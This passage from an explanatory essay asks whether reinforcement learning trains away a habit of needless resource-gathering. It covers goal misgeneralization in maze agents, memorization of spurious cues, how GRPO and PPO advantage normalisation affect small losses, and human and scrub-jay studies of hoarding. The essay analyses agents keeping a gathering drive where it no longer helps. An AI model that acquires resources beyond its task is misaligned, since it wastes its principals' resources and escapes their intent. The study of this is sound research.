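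Training only on exceptions doesn't teach the conditional skill either. Agents trained only in mazes with ten keys and three chests did worse in mazes where keys were scarce.

### Finding the exceptions automatically

The researchers also tried two methods that approximate minimax regret. *Robust prioritized level replay* samples levels from the same mix as ordinary training, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the 4,096 levels where regret seems highest. The agent learns only from the stored levels. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall. In the main experiments, these alterations couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

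To estimate regret, both methods require a value for the best reward a level allows. A practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned there. The researchers compared this estimate with the exact value, which they could calculate because the mazes were small enough to work out the best route.

In most cases, these methods showed the agent far more distinguishing levels than it would otherwise have seen. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all of them succeeded in the game cheese in the corner, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the exact calculation was highly robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, even one in 100,000. These methods took roughly twice as long as ordinary training.

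In keys and chests, however, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent is unlikely to score well by chance in a maze with few chests. If it never does, its best score there stays low, so its estimated regret is also low and the adversary is unlikely to choose that maze. The two-weight model has a similar exploration problem. ACCEL depends more on its store of levels than simple replay does, and the biased estimates harmed it more.

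Replay can't help if the training mix contains no distinguishing levels. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL could then create distinguishing levels itself, and it prevented misgeneralization even when the original mix contained none. For the delivery robot, this would mean a simulator that can shorten any errand, even if all the original errands are long.

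### A rule or a list?

An agent that stops gathering resources in the exceptions it meets during training may have learned either a general rule or a list of those exceptions. Both earn the same reward in training, but only the rule helps with a new exception.

The evidence on this comes mainly from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data where an easy cue usually gave the right answer. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared against water, and the other was to tell whether a person was blonde when hair colour correlated with gender. The rarest groups, waterbirds on land and blonde men, each made up about 1% of the data.

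The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally in training. They then compared models of different sizes:

| | Error on the worst group in training | Error on the worst group in new images |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, smallest model | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Hair colour, large models | 0% | Over 60% |
| Birds, best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Birds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

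The large models classified every exception in the training data correctly but did much worse on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing. A small model lacks the capacity to memorize the exceptions, so it has to learn a pattern that works for all the groups. The large models could have learned such a pattern too, but training led them to rely on the cue and memorize a correction for each exception.

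Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. The procedure they analyse favours the solution with the smallest weights among those with no training errors, and each memorized example makes the weights larger. A model that follows the cue has to memorize only the exceptions, while one that follows the true feature has to memorize every example in which that feature is unclear. If exceptions are rare and the cue is clearer than the true feature, following the cue requires less memorizing.

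They prove this for a simple linear model. When fewer than about one example in 2,000 is an exception and the cue is much clearer than the true feature, a model with enough capacity to memorize gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a model without that capacity can get less than a quarter wrong. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 10% of them exceptions, large models got about 55% of the worst group wrong, and the best small model got 28.5% wrong. With equal numbers of exceptions and ordinary examples, large models did better than every small one.

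Discarding ordinary examples until all groups were the same size worked. For hair colour, this left only 3.4% of the data, but a large model's error on the worst group fell to 15.1%, and its average error was only 11.1%. Removing ordinary examples helps because a model that follows the true feature then has fewer unclear examples to memorize. Counting exceptions more heavily in training doesn't have this effect in a model that can fit everything, because it doesn't change which solution has the smallest weights.

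The delivery robot could memorize in the same way. If it ran the same thousand errands repeatedly, it could learn the addresses of the short ones and stop for a battery on all the others. Its regret in training would fall to zero, as we would expect from the reply to the argument for a drive. But it would still waste time at the shelf before a short errand to a new address, and its training reward would not reflect this.

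Reinforcement learning probably encourages memorizing more when the same exceptions come back often. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' ordinary training, the mice kept meeting new mazes, so memorizing old ones would have helped little. But the mice didn't always learn a clean rule. In one test, the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze. Mice from training runs with more exceptions generally found it in more places, but some still failed at certain positions. The all-or-nothing results in the key-and-hammer puzzles look much more like the product of a single rule.

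### Why thresholds differ so much

The share of exceptions needed depends partly on how hard the relevant feature is to recognise. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. At first, the number 2 appeared in every sequence labelled "yes" and in none labelled "no", although the true rule was something else. They then replaced between 0 and 50% of the 200,000 training examples with sequences that contained a 2 but broke the true rule.

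When the true rule was "contains a 1", which is as easy to detect as a 2, replacing 0.1% of the examples (200 sequences) was enough to eliminate the errors. When the rule was "the first and last numbers are equal", the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. The network may never have learned to detect that rule reliably.

But a network can also ignore a feature it represents. Lovering and colleagues start from a 2019 finding by McCoy and colleagues about BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because both contain the same words, even though about 10% of the training examples with this kind of overlap contradicted that shortcut. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity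 with over 90% accuracy.

Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained several pretrained language models on grammar tasks. The easier the true feature was to extract before this training, relative to the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. They caution that they haven't shown this relationship to be causal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same bias in models trained by reward.

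An agent with a gathering habit has to judge whether more resources would help with the task at hand. The robot can find this on its delivery slip. In a long research project, it may be much harder to tell whether more data or computing power would help, so an agent might need many more exceptions to learn when to stop collecting them.

The prominence of the misleading cue also matters. In cheese on a dish, the researchers used six layers of the agent's input to mark the dish's position and only one to mark the cheese, to encourage agents to follow the dish. When they used one layer for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few exceptions, and adding layers for the dish made it much less so. In a simple linear network, six identical inputs have the same effect as one input whose weight is learned six times as fast. The 1% threshold for this game therefore depends partly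 on the researchers' choice to use six layers for the dish.

The thresholds also depend on how long training lasts. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training in the dish game still misgeneralized after 200 million steps, but the problem gradually went away with more training. As exceptions became rarer still, longer training helped less. Even after 1.5 billion steps, ordinary training hadn't matched what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

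The number of exceptions, like their share, does not seem to predict reliably whether they will be enough. At a share of 1%, the two cheese games each gave the agent at least 15,000 exceptional episodes in 200 million steps, but this was enough only in the dish game.

The exceptions also have to be varied enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the corner game but kept the cheese in the exceptions within a certain distance of the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did poorly at every distance. The regret-based methods succeeded in some cases, even though they could practise only on cheese near the corner.

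## Does the size of the loss matter?

Needless gathering often reduces reward very little. A language model that runs one extra search before an easy answer might lose only a few percent of its reward. In the plain policy gradient, a loss of 0.05 produces a correction a tenth as large as a loss of 0.5, so training would barely discourage this kind of gathering.

But most practical algorithms rescale rewards or advantages before updating the weights. Depending on the method, rescaling can magnify a small loss, shrink a large one or remove the loss.

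### Reward clipping

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games whose scores differ greatly in scale. To use the same learning rate for all seven, they changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points but counts as 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016). An agent trained this way maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much, so it sometimes behaves in qualitatively different ways from one trained on the original scores.

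For the delivery robot, the effect of clipping depends on when it receives the points. Suppose it loses 1 point at the shelf and gains 10 at the customer's door. Clipping leaves the −1 unchanged and turns the 10 into 1, so an errand with a stop earns 0. Skipping the stop earns 1 on short errands and an average of 0.5 on long ones, so the robot learns never to stop, even where a spare would help. Now suppose it receives a single score at the end of the errand, 9 with a stop or 10 without. Clipping turns both into 1, so training does not discourage wasted stops.

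Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with *Pop-Art*, which rescales the values the network learns to predict so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If the robot's errands all share one scale, a wasted stop still loses a tenth of what a parcel earns. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that an agent using Pop-Art reached a median score of 101% of human level across 57 Atari games without clipping, and 110% with it. The same kind of agent without Pop-Art reached about 60% with clipping and almost 0% without, so developers had good reason to rescale in some way.

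### One scale for a whole batch

PPO, the widely used policy-gradient method, usually uses a different kind of rescaling. Many implementations subtract a batch's average advantage from each advantage in the batch, then divide by the batch's standard deviation. Publications don't always mention such steps, according to *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and tiny ones can make updates vanish.

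Suppose gathering gains 1 point in common contexts and loses 0.05 in exceptions, which make up 1% of the batch, and the agent gathers 99% of the time in both. The standard deviation of the advantages is then about 0.1, so dividing by it makes them all ten times larger. An attempt that skips gathering in an exception gets an advantage of about 0.5 instead of 0.05. But an attempt that skips it in a common context gets about −10, so the exception still counts for a twentieth as much. Batch normalisation keeps the advantages in exceptions with small losses from shrinking as the agent improves elsewhere, but it doesn't change their size relative to those in common contexts.

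In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) argue against this normalisation. As a policy nears the optimum, its advantages should shrink towards zero and barely change it, but dividing by a small standard deviation turns the remaining estimation errors into large updates. Subtracting the batch average can also make a small positive advantage negative. This is a particular danger when unnecessary gathering loses little reward, because an attempt that rightly skips it earns only slightly more than usual. When Qi and colleagues removed the normalisation in a test on 1,460 mathematics problems, the model earned about as much reward in training and did better on new problems.

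### Eight attempts at one prompt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the method used in the key-and-hammer puzzles. In a group of attempts at one prompt, the advantage of attempt i is

A(i) = (R(i) − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The divisor now comes from a single prompt, so scores on an exceptional prompt are no longer scaled together with scores from common contexts. For example, on an exceptional prompt, seven of eight attempts might gather resources and score 0.95, while the eighth doesn't and scores 1.00.

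1. The group's average is 0.95625.
2. The lone attempt is 0.04375 above it, and the other seven are each 0.00625 below.
3. The standard deviation is √((0.04375² + 7 × 0.00625²)/8), or about 0.0165.
4. Dividing gives the lone attempt an advantage of about 2.65 and the others about −0.38.

If gathering had lost 0.5, the differences and the standard deviation would all be ten times as large, and the advantages would be the same. For any loss L, the lone attempt is 7L/8 above average and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so L cancels and the advantage is √7. This is also the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, since *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the limit as √(G − 1) for a group of G. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts, dividing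 by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference.

In the two-weight model, GRPO's division removes the sizes of the gain and the loss from the ratio r, leaving p/(1 − p), where p is the share of episodes that are exceptions. Suppose gathering gains 1 point in common contexts and loses 0.05 in exceptions, which make up a fifth of episodes. With a shared weight, the plain rule would take on the order of 10³² unit steps to start correcting the habit. With GRPO's division, the correction would start within a few dozen steps, whatever the size of the loss. But the division also slows the correction of mistakes that lose many points. If exceptions are 1% of episodes and gathering in them loses 20 points, r is about 0.2 under the plain rule and only 0.01 under GRPO.

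If the model gathers in all eight attempts, there is still no update. When it gathers with probability 99%, only about 8% of groups contain an attempt without gathering. If such prompts are 1% of the total, only about one prompt in 1,300 produces a useful group. With the larger groups of 64 attempts used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 47% of groups would contain an attempt without gathering.

GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of the loss's size, but exceptions still have to come up in training, and the model has to try something other than gathering when they do. If it gathers 99% of the time, the average update from a group of eight is about 18 times weaker than if it gathers half the time.

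Measurements on mathematics problems support this. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses recorded success rates on 215,608 problems to estimate that eight attempts would be all right or all wrong 44% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that problems a model failed to learn gave it an average of 2.14 usable, or mixed, groups per training run, compared with 5.26 for easy problems. When the hard problems gave a mixed group, the division magnified its differences about 17% more than for easy ones. The model had too few mixed groups, and the division wasn't what limited its learning.

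### Versions that drop the division or discard groups

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where the rewards hardly vary because the questions are too easy or too hard. Their version, *Dr. GRPO*, subtracts the group's average from each reward but doesn't divide. The extra weight gives a full-sized correction even to an exception that loses little reward, so dropping the division makes the size of the loss matter again.

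*DAPO* (2025) keeps the division but discards any group whose final answers are all correct or all wrong, even if the rewards differ, and samples more prompts to replace it. If needless gathering wastes time without making the answer wrong, all eight attempts are correct, so the group is discarded and the evidence that one attempt did better is lost.

| | Lone attempt's advantage, loss of 0.05 | Lone attempt's advantage, loss of 0.5 | All eight gather |
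|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | 2.65 | No update |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.044 | 0.44 | No update |
| DAPO, all eight answers correct | Group discarded | Group discarded | Group discarded |

If gathering makes the answer wrong, DAPO keeps the mixed group and the lone attempt gets its correction of 2.65. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), which trains models to use tools, instead keeps a group only if the variance of its rewards (the square of the standard deviation) exceeds a threshold. In the example, the variance is about 0.0003 for a loss of 0.05 and 0.03 for a loss of 0.5. A threshold between those variances would give the larger loss a full correction and the smaller one none.

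Discarding uniform groups doesn't make the model try anything new on those prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism of DAPO and instead gives harder prompts more attempts. That should help with exceptions where gathering leads to failure. But where gathering still scores 0.95, a method that measures difficulty by success would treat the prompt as easy and give it fewer attempts.

Some methods of learning from uniform groups could strengthen the habit. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses the effect of adding artificial zero-reward attempts to a group whose attempts were all correct. Adding one to a group of eight gives each original attempt an advantage of about +0.33. If all eight had gathered resources needlessly, training would reinforce that behaviour.

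GRPO also has a length bias. The original method divides each response's update by its number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes), so a long response with a negative advantage gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues identified this as a reason why wrong answers grow longer. Gathering usually makes a response longer too, which would reduce the penalty per token for gathering. Dr. GRPO removes this bias as well.

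None of these studies tests needless resource-gathering, and comparing accuracy wouldn't reveal a habit that leaves the answer correct. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps and found little difference between the variants, with Dr. GRPO at 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs and standard GRPO at 52.6%. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, so GRPO's division has some value where the better behaviour is rare.

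### When noise exceeds the loss

So far, the same behaviour has always earned the same reward, but the size of the loss matters when rewards are noisy. Suppose each attempt's reward includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times the loss of 0.05. The lone attempt that skips gathering then beats the average of the other seven only about 54% of the time. Its advantage is still typically about 1 in size, but the sign is close to random, so the average over many such groups is only about 0.09, compared with 2.65 without noise. Halving the loss would roughly halve that average.

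Noise also produces updates from groups in which every attempt made the same choice. If all eight attempts gather, their rewards still differ by chance, and the division magnifies those differences to full size. On average these updates don't favour gathering or leaving, but they add randomness that makes a small loss harder to detect. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem when another language model scores the attempts, because the advantage has the right sign only if the true difference is larger than the scoring model's error.

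In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a practical example of the division magnifying a small reward. They trained models to recommend films by rewarding titles that Reddit users had suggested. When the reward was the share of users who had named a title, a film named by one user out of 40 could earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. One such run became unstable after about 850 steps. Once they controlled the length of the lists, a similar reward worked about as well as their preferred one, so they regard the 40-fold magnification as a worst case.

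When all the attempts in a group are scored against the same random outcome, dividing by the standard deviation can bias training as well as add noise. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of random events. GRPO pushed the predictions to the highest available probability for events that happened more than half the time, and to the lowest for the rest. Dropping the division reduced the average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual frequencies) from 0.24 to 0.002. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, leaves out the division for this reason.

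The same bias could remove a useful precaution. Suppose stopping for a spare battery lowers a robot's reward by 0.05, and on 10% of days a storm makes every robot without a spare fail. Stopping earns 0.95 on average and leaving without a spare earns 0.90, so the robot should stop. But if all eight attempts in a group face the same weather, leaving without a spare earns 0.05 more in nine groups out of ten, and stopping earns 0.95 more in the tenth. After the division, both kinds of group have equally strong effects on training, so the robot learns to leave without a spare. The same distortion would reinforce a habit that usually helps a little but occasionally causes a disaster.

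### When the value estimate is wrong

PPO usually trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward the agent will receive from its current state, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Suppose the robot nearly always stops before short errands and receives 0.95, but the critic predicts only 0.90. Each unnecessary stop then gets an advantage of +0.05, while driving straight off, which the robot rarely does, gets +0.10. The critic's error is the same for both actions, so it cancels on average, and the expected update still discourages stopping. But most individual updates encourage stopping, and only the rare attempts without a stop counteract them.

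Other errors don't cancel. To reduce noise, PPO often replaces part of the actual outcome with the critic's predictions for later states. A critic that has learned the value of a spare on long errands might overrate a robot that carries one on a short errand, and predict 1.01 instead of 0.95. An advantage based on that prediction would make stopping for the spare look slightly better than leaving without it, which earns 1.00. If stopping lowered the reward by 0.5 instead of 0.05, an error of 0.06 would make little difference.

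The critic in this example predicts more than the highest possible reward. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary critics do make predictions outside the possible range, and that limiting them to that range made training more stable. For the robot, the limit would lower the prediction from 1.01 to 1.00. Stopping would no longer look better than leaving, but the prediction would still not reflect the loss of 0.05.

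The problem is worse for decisions made early in a long response. With a common setting, the weight on the final outcome falls by 1% per token, so for a decision to gather information 500 tokens before the end, the outcome's weight is less than 1%. The critic's predictions determine nearly all the rest. Qi and colleagues adjust the setting to the length of the response, which keeps the weight at about 8% even for the first token. Using only the actual outcome would remove this bias, but the model learned more slowly that way in their tests.

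## Do people and animals stop gathering when it no longer pays?

People and animals also learn from reward, and psychologists have tested what they do when gathering things or keeping options open leaves them worse off. In one set of experiments, people gave up part of their pay to hold on to options they had little use for. In another, western scrub-jays, North American birds that hide food, soon stopped hiding a food that always went bad. But when the jays had no choice of where to hide food, they kept hiding it even though they never got any back.

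All of these subjects brought earlier learning or instincts to the experiments. An adult has had years of practice at managing options, and a jay inherits an urge to hide food. If they persist in the laboratory when the behavior brings no benefit, the tendency may have formed elsewhere, where it was useful.

### Paying to keep doors open

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, describe a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. The player has a fixed number of clicks. A click inside a room pays a few cents, and the amount varies at random. A click on another door moves the player to that room but pays nothing. For some players, all three doors stay available. For others, every click shrinks the doors to the two rooms they aren't in by a fifteenth of their original width. A door disappears for good if the player ignores it for 15 clicks, but one click on it before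 then restores it to full size.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid 3¢ per click on average, so the best strategy was to pick any room and stay there. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when the doors shrank. Switching at every seventh click is enough to keep all three doors open and takes only about 14 switches.

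Some of this switching was reasonable, because nobody had told the players what the rooms paid, and a player who is still learning that has a reason to keep a door from closing. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, treat a later version of the game as an explore/exploit dilemma, a choice between using the best option found so far and learning more about the others.

Shin and Ariely therefore gave some players more information. In their second experiment, 105 people had 50 clicks each, and every room paid 6¢ on average. Some played a full practice game first. Others learned that the averages were equal and saw a graph of the three payoff distributions, but weren't told which room had which distribution. Players with either kind of information switched less overall, but shrinking doors still increased switching by about as much as before.

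Two other measures suggest that the players weren't just learning. Players with shrinking doors went to another room, clicked once and came straight back an average of 0.36 times per game, compared with 0.07 times for those with permanent doors. Each of these trips used two unpaid clicks for one more look at what the room paid. Players with shrinking doors also kept returning to every room until about click 27, whereas those with permanent doors had given one up by about click 10.

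The third experiment tested whether players had overlooked the cost. After 100 practice clicks, 86 people played 100 clicks for money, some with a 3¢ fee for each switch. Players with shrinking doors still switched more than players whose doors did not shrink (13.26 times against 5.36). Players averaged 6.65 switches with the fee and 10.8 without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

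Shin and Ariely write that the fee doubled the cost of a switch. However, the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10¢ per click, so the fee would have raised the cost only from 10¢ to 13¢. If so, switching fell by more than a third when its cost rose by 30%. That is weak support for their conclusion that the tendency persists despite the cost, and the experiment doesn't show what players would do if switching became very expensive.

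### Flexibility or dislike of loss?

A player might keep a door from disappearing to stay flexible, or because it's unpleasant to watch an option vanish. To separate these explanations, Shin and Ariely let some players bring back a door after it had gone. The fourth experiment had 91 players with 100 clicks each, and the rooms now paid averages of 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢.

| What happens to a neglected door | Average number of switches |
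|---|---|
| It stays available | 6.06 |
| It disappears for good | 12.76 |
| It disappears, but the player can bring it back free | 10.38 |
| It disappears, and bringing it back costs 6¢ | 13.00 |
| It disappears, and bringing it back costs 30¢ | 12.12 |

When bringing a door back is free, one click on a small box puts the player in the room, just as a click on the door would have. Players therefore lose nothing by letting a door vanish, yet they still switched significantly more than players with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that a dislike of losing options explains this behaviour better than a wish for flexibility. However, each group had only about 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between the groups whose doors disappeared.

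Keeping options from disappearing is usually sensible, but players in the free-return condition could see that this advice didn't apply, and following it lost them money. Players did adjust to some extent. In the first experiment, where neglected doors never came back, those with shrinking doors switched most during their second ten clicks, when doors first came close to vanishing, and less later. But even in the last ten clicks, when a rescued door could be useful for only a few moments, they switched 1.27 times on average, compared with 0.75 for players with permanent doors.

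Practice didn't remove the tendency either, and in the second experiment it widened the gap in how long players kept all three rooms in use. Shin and Ariely suggest that players who had lost doors in practice became more reluctant to lose them again. Another possibility is that players who rescue every door never find out that they could have done without it, an exploration problem shared by any agent that always gathers.

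In the first experiment, players with shrinking doors lost 14% of their possible earnings by switching, while the others lost 8%. The best strategy would have earned about $3, so the threat of losing a door cost the average player only about 18¢. People clearly brought a tendency to protect options into an unfamiliar game and kept it for the 15 minutes or so that the session lasted, but we can't tell whether they would have lost it over hundreds of games with more money at stake.

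### Points that buy nothing better

Money and loyalty points are useful only because people can exchange them for other things. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) calls such a token a *medium* and shows that adding one can change what people choose even when the final outcomes stay the same.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises an experiment in which students could work for six minutes and receive a gallon of vanilla ice cream, or work for seven minutes and receive a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. For a second group of students, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 points for pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same for both groups, but more than half of the second group chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

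Hsee and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of advantage, since 100 points looks better than 60 even if the person exchanges them for something they like less. "Get more points" is a good rule in most schemes, but not in this one. But a student might also have assumed the pistachio was better because it required more points, in which case the choice came from a mistaken inference rather than a desire for points. The two groups also contained different people, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular student would have switched.

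Money may have a similar effect outside such schemes. Spiller and Ariely (2020) mention medium maximisation alongside evidence that people respond to changes in nominal wages and prices even when real wages and prices stay the same.

People also differ in how strongly points affect them. Hsieh (2013), in *Means versus Ends*, reports three experiments in which people who believed things can change relied more on points, while those who believed things are fixed paid more attention to the final reward. The pattern reversed when Hsieh contradicted people's beliefs, and when an advertisement drew the second group's attention to the points, they became sensitive to them too.

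### More chocolate than anyone could eat

In ordinary life, it's hard to say whether someone earns too much, because savings might pay for retirement, an emergency or an inheritance. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* describes a laboratory task that Hsee and another group of colleagues designed to exclude these reasons to save.

The task in *Overearning* (2013) has two five-minute phases. In the first, people can listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. In the second, they can eat the chocolates they earned, but they forfeit any that are left. They know all of this in advance, and their only instruction is to make themselves as happy as possible. According to Chuniversiteit's summary, some participants had to hear the noise 120 times for each chocolate, and others only 20 times.

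According to an account of the study quoted in the forum thread *Mindless accumulation*, people on the better rate predicted on average that they could eat 3.75 chocolates, earned 10.74 and ate less than half of those. At 20 noises per chocolate, they listened to about 140 noises to earn chocolates beyond the number they had expected to eat.

Caution hardly explains earning nearly three times the predicted amount, since a careful person might earn only one or two extra in case they turned out to be hungrier than expected. *Overearning* calls the behaviour *mindless accumulation* and says that people tend to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. This rule wastes little when earning is slow, because people tire before they have a surplus, but it leads them to earn more than they need when earning is fast.

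In a similar experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, participants earned a chocolate for every ten noises. Some learned at 12 chocolates that they had reached a limit, while others could keep earning. All of them later rated their feelings. *Overearning* concludes that people earn too much even when it makes them less happy.

These participants could not learn from the waste, because they did all their earning before they ate anything and went through the two phases only once. Repeating the task with the same people for several days would be a fairer test of whether reward teaches people to stop.

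### What scrub-jays stop hiding

Scrub-jays can show what happens when the same animal repeatedly encounters a case where gathering doesn't pay. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, a review by Clayton, Emery and Dickinson of their own and related research, describes an experiment in which jays had 15 minutes to hide as many peanuts and wax worms, their favourite food, as they liked in a tray of sand or similar material. The researchers then took the tray away and returned it either the same afternoon or four days later.

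The peanuts were always intact when the tray came back, but the worms depended on the group:

- One group found fresh worms. These jays went on hiding more worms than peanuts on every trial except the last.
- A second group found that the worms had gone. After five trials, these jays had almost stopped hiding worms.
- A third group found worms that the researchers had made inedible. These jays were hiding fewer worms than peanuts after two trials, and by the fourth they hid hardly any worms.

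The third group still preferred fresh worms to peanuts when they could eat either straight away, so they had lost their tendency to store worms but not their taste for them. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this group learned faster than the second because an inedible worm is much clearer evidence than a missing one that hiding worms isn't worthwhile. A thief may have taken the missing worm, or the jay may have forgotten where it was.

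Other forms of hiding didn't adapt. Scrub-jays hide stones when no suitable food is around. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (de Kort, Correia and colleagues, 2007), jays that never benefited from hiding food kept doing it if they had no choice of where to put it. If they could choose between two places, or between two successive occasions, and only one was always rewarded, they quickly learned to use that one.

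| Situation | Did the jays adapt? |
|---|---|
| Stored worms vanish or go bad, but peanuts keep | Yes, they store peanuts instead |
| Food is safe in one of two places | Yes, they use the safe place |
| Food is safe on one of two occasions | Yes, they store on the safe occasion |
| Hiding never pays, and there is only one place to hide food | No, they keep hiding |
| There is no suitable food to hide | No, they hide stones |

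The jays learned what food to hide, and where and when to hide it, but not whether to hide food at all. In a further test, they could choose between a place where their food had always vanished, one where they had always been rewarded and one where they had never been rewarded. They avoided the first but used the other two equally, so they had apparently learned to avoid theft rather than to seek out the rewarded place.

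Food hiding in jays is partly a standing drive and partly a conditional skill. The general urge to hide food persists, and learning directs it towards better targets when there are any. An experimenter who offered only worms and peanuts might therefore conclude that jays hide food only when it benefits them, while one who offered a single tray and stole everything might conclude that they can't learn from the consequences.

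It also isn't clear how the jays learned. The reward for hiding a worm arrived 4 hours later on half the trials and 100 hours later on the rest, and the jays learned just as fast in a repeat with a constant delay of two days. Clayton and colleagues think these delays are far too long for the recovered worm to strengthen or weaken the act of hiding directly. Their data fit two other explanations. A jay that finds a spoiled worm might remember hiding it and so become less likely to hide worms again, or it might remember the spoiled worms the next time it has a fresh one to hide.

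Not every animal that stores food learns this. The same review cites a 2005 study by McKenzie, Bird and Roberts, in which rats kept hiding food in places where it spoiled or disappeared, even though they returned after only 45 minutes.

### Learning within a lifetime, and evolution

Clayton and colleagues consider the jay's motivation to hide things innate. Over many generations, jays that hid food presumably survived better on average, and their descendants inherited the urge. A jay will therefore hide a stone without first learning from reward that hiding is useful.

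This difference affects what the experiments can tell us about credit assignment. If evolution has made hiding satisfying in itself, a jay that hides a stone may not lower its own reward. Hiding the stone wouldn't help the jay survive or reproduce, but it would still produce the reward that the jay's brain learns from. The jay's persistence would then show that it finds hiding rewarding, rather than that reward failed to correct a useless habit.

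Evolution could have removed the urge where it was useless, but only if such cases were common enough and mattered enough to survival. Jays did not evolve in cages with one tray that a researcher empties every day. Hiding stones fits Ngo and colleagues' comparison between training and human evolution fairly well as an example of what evolution produces, though learning within a jay's lifetime adds some of the exceptions.

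Jays can also be selective about how they protect their stores. They hid about 80% of their food in shaded places when another jay was watching, but showed no preference for shade in private. Later, when they were alone, they moved many of the exposed items to new places, but mainly if another bird had watched them hide the food. Jays that had never stolen food hardly did this. The birds never got to recover the food they moved, so reward for moving it can't explain the behaviour.

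### Acting for a result, or from habit

An animal might keep gathering because it wants a particular result, or because a familiar situation triggers the action regardless of what the result is now worth. Psychologists call the first *goal-directed action* and the second *habit*. William James gave a well-known example of habit in 1890, in which someone goes upstairs to change for dinner but ends up in bed in a nightgown.

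The *outcome-devaluation test* separates the two. In the experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981) that Clayton and colleagues describe, it worked as follows:

1. Rats learned to press a lever for one food, either ordinary pellets or sugar pellets. They received the other food at times when they weren't pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers gave the rats an aversion to one of the two foods.
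3. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food came out.

The rats pressed least when they were averse to the food they had worked for. No food arrived during the test, so they couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. A rat acting purely from habit would have pressed as much as before.

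Scrub-jays passed a similar test when they searched for hidden food. The birds hid peanuts in one side of each of two trays and dog kibbles in the other. They then recovered the peanuts from one tray and the kibbles from the other. After eating plenty of powdered kibble, they mainly searched the tray that should still have contained peanuts. If they had just gone to the tray they associated more with peanuts, they would have chosen the other one, where they had both hidden and recovered peanuts.

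### When actions become habits

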